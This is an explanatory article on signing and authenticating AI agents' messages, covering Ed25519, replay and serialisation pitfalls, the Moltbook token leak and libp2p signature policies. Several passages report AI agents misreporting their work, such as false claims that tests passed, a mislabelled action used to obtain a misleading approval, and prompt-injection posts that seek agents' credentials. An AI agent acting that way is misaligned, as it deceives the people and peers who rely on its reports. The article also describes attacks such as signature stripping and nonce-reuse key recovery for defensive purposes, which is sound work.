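# Message signing and key rotation for authenticating AI agents on peer-to-peer networks

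## What a signature lets a receiver check

A digital signature is a short string of bytes that a sender computes from a message and a private key. The sender keeps the private key secret and gives out the other half of the key pair, the public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. AI agents use signatures to tell senders apart on peer-to-peer networks, where machines contact each other directly rather than through a company's server. Many of these networks drop any message without a valid signature.

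An agent here is a software process, usually driven by a language model, that sends and acts on messages without a person approving each one. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and controls the machine holding its key. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Operator and principal are often the same, as when someone runs a personal assistant on their own laptop, but a firm that runs purchasing agents for its customers is one operator with thousands of principals. A receiver may therefore want to know both which agent sent a message and who stands behind that agent. A signature is direct evidence of which agent sent the message, but linking that agent to its operator or principal requires several further assumptions.

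### Why peers sign every message

When agents communicate through a central service, the service can identify senders. Each agent logs in, often with a bearer token (a secret string that grants access to anyone who presents it), and the server attaches a name to each post. The other agents rely on the server to attach the right name. Peers have no such server, so *Message Signing*, part of the documentation for the peer-to-peer agent network Starweft, bases the authenticity of messages on signatures alone. Starweft can find peers through mDNS, a protocol that machines use to announce themselves on a local network. mDNS has no authentication, so any machine on the same network can appear as a peer.

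An encrypted connection, such as one under TLS (the protocol behind secure websites), keeps outsiders from reading or altering the traffic between two machines, and it can also establish which machine is at the other end. On a peer-to-peer network, though, that machine may be a relay, and the encryption doesn't stop it from rewriting a message before passing it on. A signature stays with the message across any number of relays, so the receiver can still check whether the message was altered. In Starweft, the relays can also check the signature without decoding the body, so they can stop a forged message before it reaches the receiver.

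A signature can also be checked after the connection closes. Only the sender's private key could have produced it, so the receiver can use it to show a third agent what the sender wrote. A transcript of an encrypted connection usually cannot prove this, because the two machines share the keys that protect the connection and either could have produced any part of the transcript. Signing does not hide the message, so a network that wants both secrecy and lasting proof of origin has to encrypt as well as sign. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026), a protocol for messages that carry evidence for their claims, leaves confidentiality to TLS.

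### How Ed25519 works

Bernstein, Duif and colleagues published the signature scheme Ed25519 in 2011. Its public keys take 32 bytes and its signatures 64, and a $390 processor of the time could make 108,000 signatures a second and check 71,000. Size and speed matter when agents sign everything. According to the decision record *Use Ed25519 for agent identity* (2026), Microsoft chose Ed25519 over the older RSA scheme for its AgentMesh toolkit because RSA would have made keys, signatures and documents larger in a system whose agents sign and check repeatedly. As a result, older systems built only for RSA need an adapter.

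The scheme rests on an operation that is easy to do and hard to undo. Take a fixed point B on a particular curve and a secret whole number a. A rule for adding points gives a·B, meaning B added to itself a times, and repeated doubling makes this quick even when a has 77 digits. Going back from a·B to a is another matter: the designers' page, *Ed25519*, puts the average cost of the best known attacks above 2^140 bit operations. (A large enough quantum computer would change that.)

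Josefsson and Liusvaara (2017), in *Edwards-Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (EdDSA)*, set out the procedure that software follows. Generating a key pair happens once:

1. Draw 32 random bytes. This is the seed, and it is the private key that the operator has to protect.
2. Hash the seed with SHA-512, a function that turns any input into 64 random-looking bytes.
3. Set a few bits of the first 32 bytes to fixed values and read the result as the number a. Keep the other 32 bytes as a second secret, the prefix.
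4. Compute the public key A = a·B.

Signing a message M takes four more steps:

1. Hash the prefix followed by M to get a number r, the nonce ("number used once").
2. Compute R = r·B, the commitment.
3. Hash R, A and M together to get a number k, the challenge: k = H(R, A, M).
4. Compute S = r + ka, the response, keeping only the remainder on division by L, a prime slightly larger than 2^252.

The signature is R followed by S. The receiver, who has A, M, R and S, recomputes k and accepts the message if

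S·B = R + k·A.

A correctly computed signature always passes, because S·B = (r + ka)·B = r·B + k·(a·B). The names of the parts come from an older, interactive proof in which one party commits to R, the other picks a random k, and the first answers with S. In a signature, a hash supplies k instead. A forger who doesn't know a could choose S and k first and then solve the equation for R, but the signature would pass only if the hash of that R equaled the chosen k, and the chance of this is negligible.

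Two details of the check matter on a network with many receivers. First, the receiver must reject any S that is not smaller than L. Otherwise anyone could add L to the S of a genuine signature and get a second valid signature for the same message, which would defeat software that recognises repeats by their signatures. Second, the specification's equation multiplies both sides by 8, but software may check the equation without that multiplication. The multiplied version accepts a few unusual signatures that the plain one rejects. Josefsson and Liusvaara note that such disagreement between receivers is undesirable in some applications. Relaying is plausibly one of them, since one relay could forward a message that the next one drops.

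### A toy version

Powers of 2 modulo 23 follow the same arithmetic, with numbers small enough to check by hand. "Modulo 23" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23. Raising 2 to a power corresponds to multiplying B by a number, and multiplying two powers corresponds to adding two points. Since 2^11 = 2048 = 89 × 23 + 1, the powers repeat every eleven steps. Exponents can therefore be reduced modulo 11, and 11 corresponds to L.

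| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^n mod 23 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 9 | 18 | 13 | 3 | 6 | 12 |

If the secret is a = 7, the public key is A = 2^7 = 13. To sign, the agent takes the nonce r = 4 and computes R = 2^4 = 16. Suppose hashing R, A and the message gives k = 5. Then S = 4 + 5 × 7 = 39, which is 6 modulo 11, and the signature is the pair (16, 6).

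Working modulo 23, the receiver computes 2^S = 2^6 = 18 and R × A^k = 16 × 13^5 = 16 × 4 = 18. The two values match, so the signature is valid. If a relay changes the message so that the hash gives k = 6, the first value is still 18, but the second becomes 16 × 13^6 = 16 × 6 = 4, and the receiver drops the message.

Ed25519 does the same with points on a curve. The numbers in this example are too small to give any security, because anyone can look up 13 in the table and find the secret 7, and a forger who guesses k in advance succeeds one time in eleven.

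### Why a nonce must never serve two messages

An observer of one signature knows S and k but neither r nor a, so S = r + ka is one equation with two unknowns. A second message signed with the same r gives another equation, and subtracting the two yields S − S′ = (k − k′)a. In the toy example, suppose the second message has the challenge 6, so its response is 4 + 6 × 7 = 46, or 2 modulo 11. The observer sees that both signatures have R = 16 and solves 6 − 2 = (5 − 6)a to get a = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. With a, the observer can sign any message as that agent.

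The older scheme DSA fails in the same way, and *DSA Nonce Vulnerabilities* (2026) shows that two signatures are enough to recover the key even when their nonces differ, if a known linear rule leads from one nonce to the next. Sony lost control of PlayStation 3 software signing after using the same nonce repeatedly. *Ed25519* presents its handling of nonces as an answer to that failure. Because r is a hash of the secret prefix and the message, different messages get unrelated nonces, and signing doesn't need fresh random numbers, which could be of poor quality. Signing the same message twice only produces the same signature again.

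Some software loses this protection by letting the caller of the signing function supply the public key A. The nonce depends only on the seed and the message, but the challenge k also depends on A. *Double Public Key Signing Function Oracle Attack on EdDSA Software Implementations* (2023) describes how an attacker can request signatures on the same message with two different public keys, receive two signatures with equal R and different k, and solve for the secret. A signing service that an agent can call should therefore derive A from the seed rather than accept it from the caller.

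A case from November 2025 may show a subtler failure. After a theft of about $30 million from its wallet on the Solana blockchain, which uses Ed25519, the South Korean exchange Upbit found a flaw that could let outsiders work out private keys from its public transactions, according to Protos' *Upbit uncovers private key vulnerability after $30M hack*. Kim (2025) reports that a Korean expert outside Upbit inferred that the signatures had slightly biased nonces, which an attacker could detect across millions of transactions. If the expert is right, Upbit's software probably did not derive its nonces in the prescribed way, since the prescribed hash leaves no bias that anyone knows how to exploit.

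### What the signed bytes must include

A signature covers only the bytes that the signer signed. If an agent signs just the words "Yes, go ahead", anyone who sees the message can resend it the next day, or send it to a different agent as the answer to a different question, and the signature will still verify because the signed bytes have not changed. Resending a genuine signed message so that the receiver acts on it again is called a replay, and checking the signature alone cannot detect it.

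The defence lies in what the agent signs along with the text. The Rust library open_agent_id builds the signed bytes of a message from nine lines: a tag naming the protocol and version, the message type, a unique identifier, the sender, the recipients in sorted order, a reference to any earlier message, the time of signing, the time of expiry, and a hash of the body. With the recipient inside the signature, a message to one agent is no use against another. The expiry time limits how long a copy stays usable, and the unique identifier lets a receiver recognise and refuse a second copy before then. The sender's name lets the receiver check that the claimed name and the key go together. (Protocol documents often call the unique number a nonce too. It is public, and it has nothing to do with the secret r.)

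The tag at the front identifies the signature's purpose. An agent may use one key to sign chat messages, log-ins and permissions, and without a tag someone could present a signature made for one purpose as if it were made for another. In Ghosh's scheme, the signer and receiver each add a tag to the bytes before hashing, with different tags for messages and grants of authority. The tag is not sent with the data, so the sender cannot choose which one the receiver uses. Josefsson and Liusvaara offer a variant of Ed25519 with a built-in slot for such a tag, but they report that software support for the variants is much worse than for plain Ed25519. That may be why agent protocols write the tag into the signed text.

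To log in to a registry with open_agent_id, an agent signs only its identifier, the time and a random number. The signature doesn't cover the request itself, so someone who got hold of the log-in headers could attach them to a different request, much like a bearer token, while the timestamp was still fresh (the library recommends a limit of 300 seconds either way). The registry could prevent this by remembering which random numbers it had already seen.

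A signed expiry time is useful only if the receiver checks it. The library's function for verifying messages checks the signature but leaves the expiry to the program that calls it, as a comment in the code warns. A program that relies on this function alone will accept a signed message long after it expires. Ghosh requires a receiver's record of past message identifiers to survive restarts and to be shared by all copies of the receiver, since otherwise an attacker could replay a message to a copy that had not seen it.

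Josefsson and Liusvaara warn that processing unverified data is mostly unsafe and say the receiver should hold the entire message until it has checked the signature. For an agent driven by a language model, this means checking the signature before any of the text reaches the model, because the text can change what the model does next.

### Why both sides must serialise a message identically

Agents mostly exchange JSON, a text format of named fields in which the same content can be written in many ways. For example, {"z": 1, "a": 2} and {"a":2,"z":1} mean the same thing to a program but are different bytes with different hashes. If the receiver's software reads a message and rewrites it with the fields in another order before verifying it, a valid signature will fail.

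Canonical serialisation uses a fixed rule to turn any given content into exactly one string of bytes, and both sides apply it before hashing. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines the rule that several agent protocols have adopted. It sorts the field names, writes each number in one standard form and escapes as few characters as possible. Starweft uses a simpler rule, which sorts names at every level, keeps list items in their original order and drops extra spaces.

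A home-made rule can also make the opposite and more dangerous mistake of giving two different messages the same bytes. The function in open_agent_id puts each field name between quotation marks without escaping any inside the name. A body with one field, whose name is the seven characters `a":1,"b` and whose value is 2, therefore comes out as `{"a":1,"b":2}`, the same as an ordinary body with two fields, a and b. A relay could swap one for the other and the signature would still verify. Few programs would do anything useful with the odd body, but a program that accepted it would be acting on content that the sender never signed.

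Receivers can also read identical bytes differently. Ghosh found that one JSON reader turns 1e400 into infinity while another reports an error, and that one common piece of software reads the network address 0127.0.0.1 as 87.0.0.1 while another reads it as 127.0.0.1. Two receivers could therefore verify the same signature and then connect to different machines. To prevent this, a PCM receiver first rejects any message with duplicate field names, oversized integers or numbers that overflow, before checking anything else. A claim about an address never counts as proven if software could read that address in two ways.

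Another option is to sign the body exactly as sent. open_agent_id does this for web requests, hashing the raw bytes. This is simpler and works as long as nothing re-encodes the message in transit.

### How the receiver comes by the right key

The verification equation takes the public key A as given. An impostor can generate a key pair, sign with it and pass the check against that pair's public key. So the receiver also needs a reason to believe that a key belongs to a particular agent.

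One method is to use a self-certifying identifier, a name that is a public key or that anyone can compute from one. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026), a protocol for identifying agents and tracking delegation, uses names that start with "aip:key:ed25519:" and continue with the key itself, so a receiver doesn't have to look up the key or trust a third party. But a stranger can learn very little from a string of random-looking characters, and as Prakash observes of similar identifiers, the receiver still needs some outside reason to trust one. Such names are also free to make. A key pair starts from 32 random bytes, and one party can create thousands of them to pass for thousands of parties, which is called a Sybil attack.

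A receiver can also pin keys, which means remembering the key a peer showed at first contact and rejecting a different one later. Pinning protects every contact except the first. Starweft lets an operator enter a peer's key by hand, and it also lets peers exchange keys in messages that describe their capabilities. A key entered by hand is as trustworthy as the channel it came through. When a newly discovered peer sends its own key, a valid signature shows only that the peer holds that key, and mDNS does not verify the name the peer gives.

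The remaining common method is a registry, a service that records which public key belongs to which agent name or address. This brings back a third party, though a receiver need not consult it for every message. Prakash describes a related method, in which an agent's name points to a web domain that publishes a signed document containing the agent's keys. According to Prakash, the signature exposes tampering even after someone has compromised the domain. This protects only receivers who already know the key, because whoever controls the domain could publish a new document with a new key and sign it with that key.

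Key rotation replaces an agent's key with a new one while peers continue to treat the agent as the same one. Revocation declares that a key must no longer be accepted. Both are hard to combine with the methods above. A receiver that rejects every unfamiliar key will reject an agent's own replacement key as well as a thief's, and an agent whose name is its key cannot change the key without changing the name.

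### From "this signature verifies" to "this person meant it"

A receiver takes four steps to conclude from a valid signature that some person wanted the message sent, and each step needs an assumption that the signature does not establish.

| What the receiver concludes | What the receiver assumes |
|---|---|
| The rightful holder of the key signed these bytes | The key is secret |
| This agent sent the message | The key belongs to this agent |
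| The message is what the agent's operator set it up to send | The agent runs as intended |
| This person meant it | The agent acts for this person |

A successful check shows only that the signer had the private key, which may have been stolen (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026, *Who is the 'I' in AI?*). Hudson Rock, a firm that tracks data-stealing malware, found an infected machine from which such malware had taken the files of OpenClaw, a personal AI agent. One file held the private key that the victim's device used for signing, so the thief could sign messages as that device. The malware had no module for stealing from agents, but it collected files with promising names, and the key was stored in an ordinary file. Ghosh's design protects the key better by having a separate service hold every key and sign on request. An attacker who takes over the agent cannot copy the key, but can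 still ask the service to sign messages.

The second assumption depends on the pinning, registry or name that linked the key to the agent. It is also weak because an operator can copy the key to a second machine or move it to a different program, and signatures made there look exactly like the earlier ones. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) points out that identity standards tie a subject to a key but don't specify what computation acts under that key. "This agent" therefore means whatever software can currently use the key.

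The assumption that the agent runs as intended is probably least reliable when the agent is a language model. Such an agent reads web pages, emails and messages from strangers, any of which can contain instructions that the model follows, an attack known as prompt injection. A hijacked agent still has its key, so it can still sign messages. As Ghosh writes, "A lying agent that signs with its own key signs its own lie." Even without an attacker, a model can report success after a tool has failed.

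Ghosh measured how much this matters with 926 messages from real runs, 712 of which contained lies, such as false reports that tests had passed or that a person had approved a refund. Plain A2A, Google's protocol for messages between agents, accepted all 712. Three other protocols stacked together, one of them a standard for signing web requests, still accepted 51.3%. PCM accepted 10, each citing a test run that had passed before later changes broke the code. Ghosh designed both the benchmark and PCM, and modelled the other protocols from their specifications. Most of the lies concern things the other protocols were not designed to check, so the gap reflects a missing function more than any fault in their signatures. PCM requires records from a log that the agent cannot write to, so the receiver has to trust whoever runs the log.

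The operator can break the same link on purpose. Ramil and colleagues describe an agent that registers a valid identifier, earns a good reputation and then switches to a malicious model, while its signatures all still verify. They propose checking a fingerprint of the model and a record of its behaviour alongside the key. In their example, an agent documented as answering within 200 milliseconds takes 220, but they acknowledge that either a busy machine or a swapped model could explain the delay. Suzuki computes a network's weights from the agent's private key, so that a blockchain can reject a substitute network at every step. The network has only 416 weights, far fewer than a language model has, and the method does not guarantee that the key is kept safe or that the operator behaves well.

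For the last step, the receiver needs evidence about a person, usually another signature. In *AESP* (2026), a protocol for agents that spend money, a person signs a certificate that names the agent's public key, what the agent may do, the most it may spend on its own and when the certificate expires. *HDP* (2026) extends the idea to tasks that pass through several agents. A first signature records the person's authorisation and its scope, and each agent that takes on the task adds a signed entry. Organisations can do something similar with records, and *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards, cites a call for every agent's credentials to have an owner on file. The receiver must then repeat the earlier checks on the person's key, because the person's signature is useful evidence only if that key is secret and the receiver has a reason to connect it with that person.

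The receiver must also check that the requested action falls within the range the certificate covers. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) separates evidence that a principal gave an agent authority from evidence that a specific request falls within the rules. Even a recorded approval of a single action can mislead, because agents choose the labels of their own actions. Ghosh describes an agent that labels the reading of a file "refund-81-approved", has a person approve it, and then tells another agent that the person approved refund 81. An early draft of PCM treated that claim as proven. The current version requires the receiver to trace the approval back to the action the person was shown and compare that action with the request, since approval of a $5 refund does not cover a $50 refund.

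## Moltbook: an agent network that used copyable tokens

Moltbook is an internet forum where AI agents post, comment and vote while people watch. Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026, and within days it listed 1.5 million agents, many running on OpenClaw. It is an ordinary website with a central database, not a peer-to-peer network, and its agents identified themselves with bearer tokens instead of signatures. The same week, outsiders found that anyone could read and change the database. The fault showed what someone can do with a stolen token and how many owners the agents had, a figure that agent networks rarely publish.

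### One string per agent

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) reports that an agent could join Moltbook with a single request that needed no login. The site issued the agent an API key, a long secret string that the agent then sent with every request. A person claimed the agent by email and with a public post on X. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) gives the post's usual wording as "I'm claiming my AI agent 'AgentName' on @moltbook".

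A server that uses tokens identifies the author of a post by looking up the token it received and attaching the name stored with it. The token is the same for every post, and the server cannot distinguish a copy from the original, so anyone who has the token controls the whole account. An agent that signs its messages sends a different signature with each one, calculated from the message and a private key that never leaves the agent's machine. The server can check the signature but could not have produced it.

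A token can also leak from the agent's side. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) classified 228,684 posts from Moltbook's first seventeen days and found some that targeted credentials. One asked other agents for their secret API keys. Another, headed "URGENT: Execute these 3 upvotes right now", supplied a command that attached the reader's own token to a vote. Signing would help against the first post if the agent's language model could not read the private key, but it would not help against the second, because an agent that obeyed the post would sign the vote too.

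### A database without row-level rules

*Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security firm Wiz, gives the fullest account of the fault. Wiz researcher Gal Nagli examined the site. Moltbook kept its data in Supabase, a hosted database that web pages can query directly. Supabase expects a site to include a public key in the code it sends to every visitor's browser. This key only identifies the project and isn't used for signing. Row-level security protects the data with rules that determine which rows each visitor may read or change. A typical rule would let an agent's owner see that agent's token but no others.

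Moltbook had no such rules. Schlicht had announced that he "didn't write a single line of code" for the site and had left the work to AI. Wiz's researchers found the public key within minutes, queried the database for three agents' names and API keys, and received them. Error messages then helped them find the other tables.

They could read about 1.5 million tokens, including those of the site's best-known agents. Anyone with one of these tokens could post and send messages as the agent it belonged to. They could also read about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents, a few of which contained working credentials for other services, such as OpenAI keys. The agent records also included the codes that people used to claim ownership of their agents, so the link between agent and owner was exposed along with the agent's login.

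The database also accepted changes. With one request, Wiz replaced the title and text of an existing post without changing the rest of the record. Other agents read these posts and may follow instructions in them, so an attacker could have put a prompt injection under the name of an agent that many others read.

Wiz contacted Schlicht at 21:48 UTC on 31 January. The site closed access to the tables holding tokens and email addresses by 23:29 and to the private messages by 00:13, but anyone could still edit posts until 00:44. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same fault independently, and 404 Media reported it. It is unclear whether anyone malicious also found it. Posts made with a copied token carry no sign of it, so forged posts can't be told apart from genuine ones afterward.

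*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) describes how Moltbook then went offline for about 44 hours and reset every token. Owners had to set up their agents again by hand. The site could not safely send each new token to whoever presented the old one, because a thief might have presented it first.

### What signatures would have changed

Suppose each agent had generated an Ed25519 key pair, registered the public key and signed every post. The leaked table would then have held 1.5 million public keys, which are no use for writing posts. Nobody would have needed a new credential, although the site would have had to check that no one had altered the stored keys. The tools for this are not exotic. *moltauth*, an open-source project for applications of Moltbook's kind, offers Ed25519 signatures with, in its developer's words, "no tokens to steal". (There are still private keys to steal, as Hudson Rock's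 infected machine showed, but a thief has to take them from one machine at a time.)

Moltbook could have prevented the theft of tokens without using signatures. It could have stored only a hash of each token and compared it with the hash of the token in each incoming request. Signatures have a clearer advantage when the attacker can write to the database.

| What the attacker does | Plain tokens, as on Moltbook | Hashed tokens | Signed posts |
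|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the stored credentials | Can act as every agent | Gets nothing usable | Gets only public keys |
| Edits a stored post | Readers cannot tell | Readers cannot tell | The signature no longer verifies |
| Overwrites an agent's stored credential | Takes over the account | Takes over the account | Deceives readers who get the key from the site, but not those who pinned it |
| Deletes a post | Readers cannot tell | Readers cannot tell | Readers usually cannot tell |

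Reading agents would have noticed Wiz's edit only if the site had stored the signature and delivered it with the post, and the agents had checked it. If the site had checked each signature on arrival and then thrown it away, an edit made afterwards would have gone unnoticed.

The reader would also need to get the author's public key from somewhere other than the open database. Wiz could at first write to every table, so an attacker with the same access could have replaced an agent's public key with their own, rewritten the agent's posts and signed them with the matching private key. An agent that had pinned the original key would have detected the change, but one reading the author for the first time would not.

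### What would have failed anyway

The private conversations would still have leaked, because signing does not hide a message's contents. To prevent this, senders would have had to encrypt each message so that only the recipient's agent could read it. The database would then have held only unreadable text, which would also have protected the OpenAI keys that some agents had sent each other.

Signatures also would not have kept people from posting as agents. Moltbook was meant for AI agents only, but a person with a token could post by sending the same web request as an agent. If the site had required a signature, the person could have made one with a short script, because a private key works the same whether a language model, a script or a person uses it.

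Li tried to estimate how common this was from the timing of posts. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, so Li took regular gaps between posts as a sign that an agent was running by itself and irregular gaps as a sign that a person was prompting it. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were regular by this measure and 54.8% were irregular. The second figure probably overestimates human influence. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that on 5 February, in the middle of Li's two-week period, Moltbook began telling agents to check in every 30 minutes instead of every few hours, so an agent that followed its instructions throughout could look irregular. Timing is still about the only evidence available to an outsider, since a signature would not show whether a person had prompted the post.

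Registration would also have stayed unlimited. Nagli told Nolan that he could register a million agents in minutes (*Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, 2026). The Daily Wire reported that he had registered about 500,000 of the 1.5 million agents.

### Why counting keys does not count people

The owners table that Wiz read had about 17,000 entries, which works out to 88 agents per owner. Visitors to the site saw only the number of agents. A Sybil attack exploits this gap wherever each identity gets an equal say, such as in a vote, a reputation score or an agent's check of a claim with several peers. Tran (2026), in *Lessons from Moltbook*, warns that an operator could use a fleet of agents to make a claim look like the consensus of independent voices.

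Nagli's accounts show how cheap this can be. Suppose an agent picks three Moltbook accounts at random and believes whatever at least two of them tell it. If one person controls 500,000 of 1.5 million accounts, the chance of controlling at least two of the three is

3 × (1/3)² × (2/3) + (1/3)³ = 7/27,

or about 26%. Registering another million accounts brings that person's share to 60%, and the chance rises to 65%. Asking more accounts would then only help the attacker, since a larger sample is more likely to reflect the attacker's majority.

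Requiring key pairs would not slow this down. Generating an Ed25519 key pair takes roughly as much work as making a signature. At the signing speed that Bernstein and colleagues reported in 2011, one machine could generate a key pair for each of Moltbook's 1.5 million agents in about 14 seconds, and every signature made with those keys would verify.

Signatures that verify under the same public key were made with the same private key. But if the public keys differ, a receiver can't tell whether the signers do too, because nothing in a key links it to the other keys its holder has made. A receiver that needs to count people must therefore rely on something people can't produce at will, such as a payment, an official document or an account that is hard to get.

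### Limits of the owner count

The ratio of 88 to one is an average, and almost no one had that many agents. Without Nagli's test accounts, it falls to about 59. Most of the remaining agents did nothing visible either. Li found posts or comments from only 55,932 agents in the first fourteen days. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected agent profiles up to 9 March and found 106,916 linked X accounts, all but eight of which had exactly one agent.

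The two descriptions are consistent if most registered agents never had an owner on record. A script could register thousands of agents, but claiming each one required an X account. Moltbook's own figures for June 2026 support this explanation, since people had verified about 207,000 of some 2.9 million registered agents. The 17,000 owners were therefore probably people who had claimed one or two agents, while a much smaller group used scripts to register most of the 1.5 million.

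An entry in the owners table is not necessarily one person, though, because one person can hold several X accounts and a company can share one. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude from the one-to-one pattern that Moltbook had no bot farms, but the pattern would look the same if someone had opened a new X account for every agent. They also found that 71% of the linked accounts had neither a picture nor a description. Those accounts could have been opened in this way, but they could equally belong to people who joined X only to claim an agent.

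Li's evidence makes the stronger conclusion hard to accept. Four accounts wrote 32% of all the comments in Li's first data set, nearly all of them on one day. Comments from at least two of the four appeared on 877 posts, typically 12 seconds apart. Li attributes all four accounts to one operator. Their comments were more varied in text than the average account's, which is some evidence against this, but one operator could have given each account different prompts. The four seem at least to have run on shared or coordinated software, which a count of X accounts would not have revealed.

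Even with an accurate count of owners, a receiver would not know who runs the machine that holds an agent's token or whom the agent is acting for. The claim post shows only that someone who controlled an X account said the agent was theirs.

### Checks added since the incident

Moltbook has since added limits and tests. From 8 February, an agent could make only three posts and 20 comments in its first 24 hours, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found that new agents' average first-day activity fell by 88%. A cap like this stops floods like the one 10a Labs recorded on 31 January, when one account published 4,999 posts in a minute. It is much weaker against someone with many accounts, because a thousand new agents can still make 3,000 posts on their first day.

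The site also began to set a puzzle that is easy for a language model but slow for a person. 10a Labs dates the puzzle to early February, while Zerhoudi and colleagues first found a version in the site's instructions of 25 February. A person can pass the puzzle to a model and post the answer, so a correct answer shows at most that the sender has access to a model. In the week after 25 February, the share of posts flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. Moltbook loosened its rules on following other agents in the same update, so the puzzle may not have caused the rise, but it did not prevent it.

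Meta bought Moltbook in March. Vishal Shah, a Meta vice-president, described the purchase internally as establishing "a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners", according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'*. The link between agent and owner is still weak compared with schemes such as AgentMesh and Clawdentity, which tie an agent to a responsible person. For interviews in July and August, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) traced the people behind agents through the X accounts linked to the agents' profiles, and could consider only agents whose users were identifiable that way (*Looking for Something Weird to Happen*).

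## libp2p: refusing unsigned messages, or refusing signed ones

Every post on Moltbook passed through one website, which assigned the author's name. libp2p is a networking library for systems without a central website like this. The blockchains Ethereum and Filecoin use it, as do some newer agent networks. One of these, OpenMolt, runs a small program beside each agent that holds the agent's Ed25519 key and connects the agent to others through libp2p. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which an agent broadcasts a short task summary over a library such as libp2p, and other agents use their language models to decide whether to offer help.

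### How messages spread

These broadcasts use a publish-subscribe system, or pubsub. An agent subscribes to a topic and receives whatever anyone publishes there, and the publisher doesn't need to know who has subscribed. In GossipSub, the version that Psaras (2020) describes, each peer forwards full messages to a few neighbours, called its mesh. It sends other peers only the identifiers of recent messages, so they can ask for any they missed.

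By default, a peer aims for six mesh neighbours per topic. In a topic with 1,000 equally active agents, more than 99% of the messages an agent receives therefore come from authors outside its mesh. The receiver's own software records which neighbour delivered a message from the connection it arrived on, so nobody can fake this, but the author's name is inside the message, where any relay could change it.

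In the pubsub specification, whyrusleeping, protolambda and colleagues (2020), who go by their GitHub names, define six fields:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| from | The author's peer ID |
| seqno | A number that the author increases with every message |
| topic | The topic |
| data | The content |
| signature | The author's signature |
| key | The author's public key, if the peer ID does not contain it |

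The author puts the tag "libp2p-pubsub:" in front of the message and signs the result. By default, the from and seqno fields together identify the message, and peers use this identifier to discard duplicates. The binary format has no canonical form, so a relay that decodes and re-encodes a message can break a valid signature, as with JSON.

A peer ID is a self-certifying identifier. An Ed25519 key is short enough to fit inside it, so the receiver can read the key in the message's `from` field. An RSA key is too long, so an RSA peer ID contains only a hash of the key. The message carries the key itself, and the receiver has to check that the key matches the hash. The JavaScript version of GossipSub left out this check, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Libp2p/Gossipsub package* (2026). An attacker could put a victim's RSA peer ID in `from`, sign with a different key and attach that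 key, and the message would pass as the victim's. The Rust version had an earlier, worse fault. It accepted any Ed25519 signature of the right length, according to RustSec, which tracks flaws in Rust software.

### Two strict policies and two lax ones

Under the policy called StrictSign, a peer signs everything it publishes. It drops any message that lacks an author, sequence number or signature, or whose signature fails, and doesn't forward it. This is the default. (The agent network x0x also drops unsigned messages.)

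Under StrictNoSign, a peer publishes messages without the from, seqno, signature and key fields, and drops any message that contains one of them. The fields must be absent, not just empty.

libp2p also had two lax policies, which differ only in whether the peer signs its own messages.

| Policy | Own messages | Valid signature | Invalid signature | No signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrictSign | Signed | Accepts | Drops | Drops |
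| StrictNoSign | Unsigned | Drops | Drops | Accepts |
| LaxSign | Signed | Accepts | Drops | Accepts |
| LaxNoSign | Unsigned | Accepts | Drops | Accepts |

### How an attacker strips a signature

LaxSign checks a signature only if the message has one, and an attacker can decide whether it does. For example, a purchasing agent, Buyer, might send an order to several suppliers through a malicious relay. Each version of the order below has Buyer in the from field and 17 as its sequence number.

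| Version | Data | Signature | StrictSign supplier | LaxSign supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's original | Order 10 units | Valid | Accepts | Accepts |
| Relay alters the text | Order 1,000 units | Invalid | Drops | Drops |
| Relay also deletes the signature | Order 1,000 units | None | Drops | Accepts |

In the last version, the LaxSign supplier has no signature to check and accepts Buyer's name without proof. The relay didn't need a genuine order to start from, because a program that turns signing off can name any peer ID as the author, as Subsocial's *Enum libp2p::gossipsub::MessageAuthenticity* documents for the Rust version. Buyer can't prevent this by always signing, because the suppliers also accept messages from peers that never sign.

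A supplier that accepts the altered copy first will also discard the genuine order as a duplicate, because both have the same identifier and the Go version stores identifiers for 120 seconds by default.

In a forum thread, *Proposal for removing unsigned messages in go-libp2p-pubsub*, one developer argued that requiring signatures would end this kind of impersonation and let peers filter messages early. Another replied that a private network may not need signatures, and that they add a lot to small messages. A signature does add a lot to a message like OpenMolt's sample "disk usage >90% on node-7", which is 25 bytes long, because an Ed25519 signature is 64 bytes. But a network that doesn't want signatures can use StrictNoSign, so the reply doesn't justify accepting both signed and unsigned messages.

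Mixing them also means that whether a message is accepted depends on which peer receives it. A lax peer may forward an unsigned message that its own policy allows to a StrictSign neighbour, which will reject the message and may penalise the lax peer for sending it. whyrusleeping and colleagues call lax checking both insecure and non-deterministic. The Go documentation on pkg.go.dev now marks both lax policies as deprecated and recommends turning signatures strictly on or strictly off. libp2p's *Enumeration SignaturePolicy* lists only the two strict policies for the JavaScript version.

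### Spam with valid signatures

OpenMolt advertises that its signed agent profiles make spoofing "cryptographically impossible". At most, this means nobody can sign as an existing public key without the matching private key. OpenMolt also lets agents claim readable names such as "swift-falcon", but a claim expires after 24 hours unless the agent's software renews it. A different key could then hold the same name.

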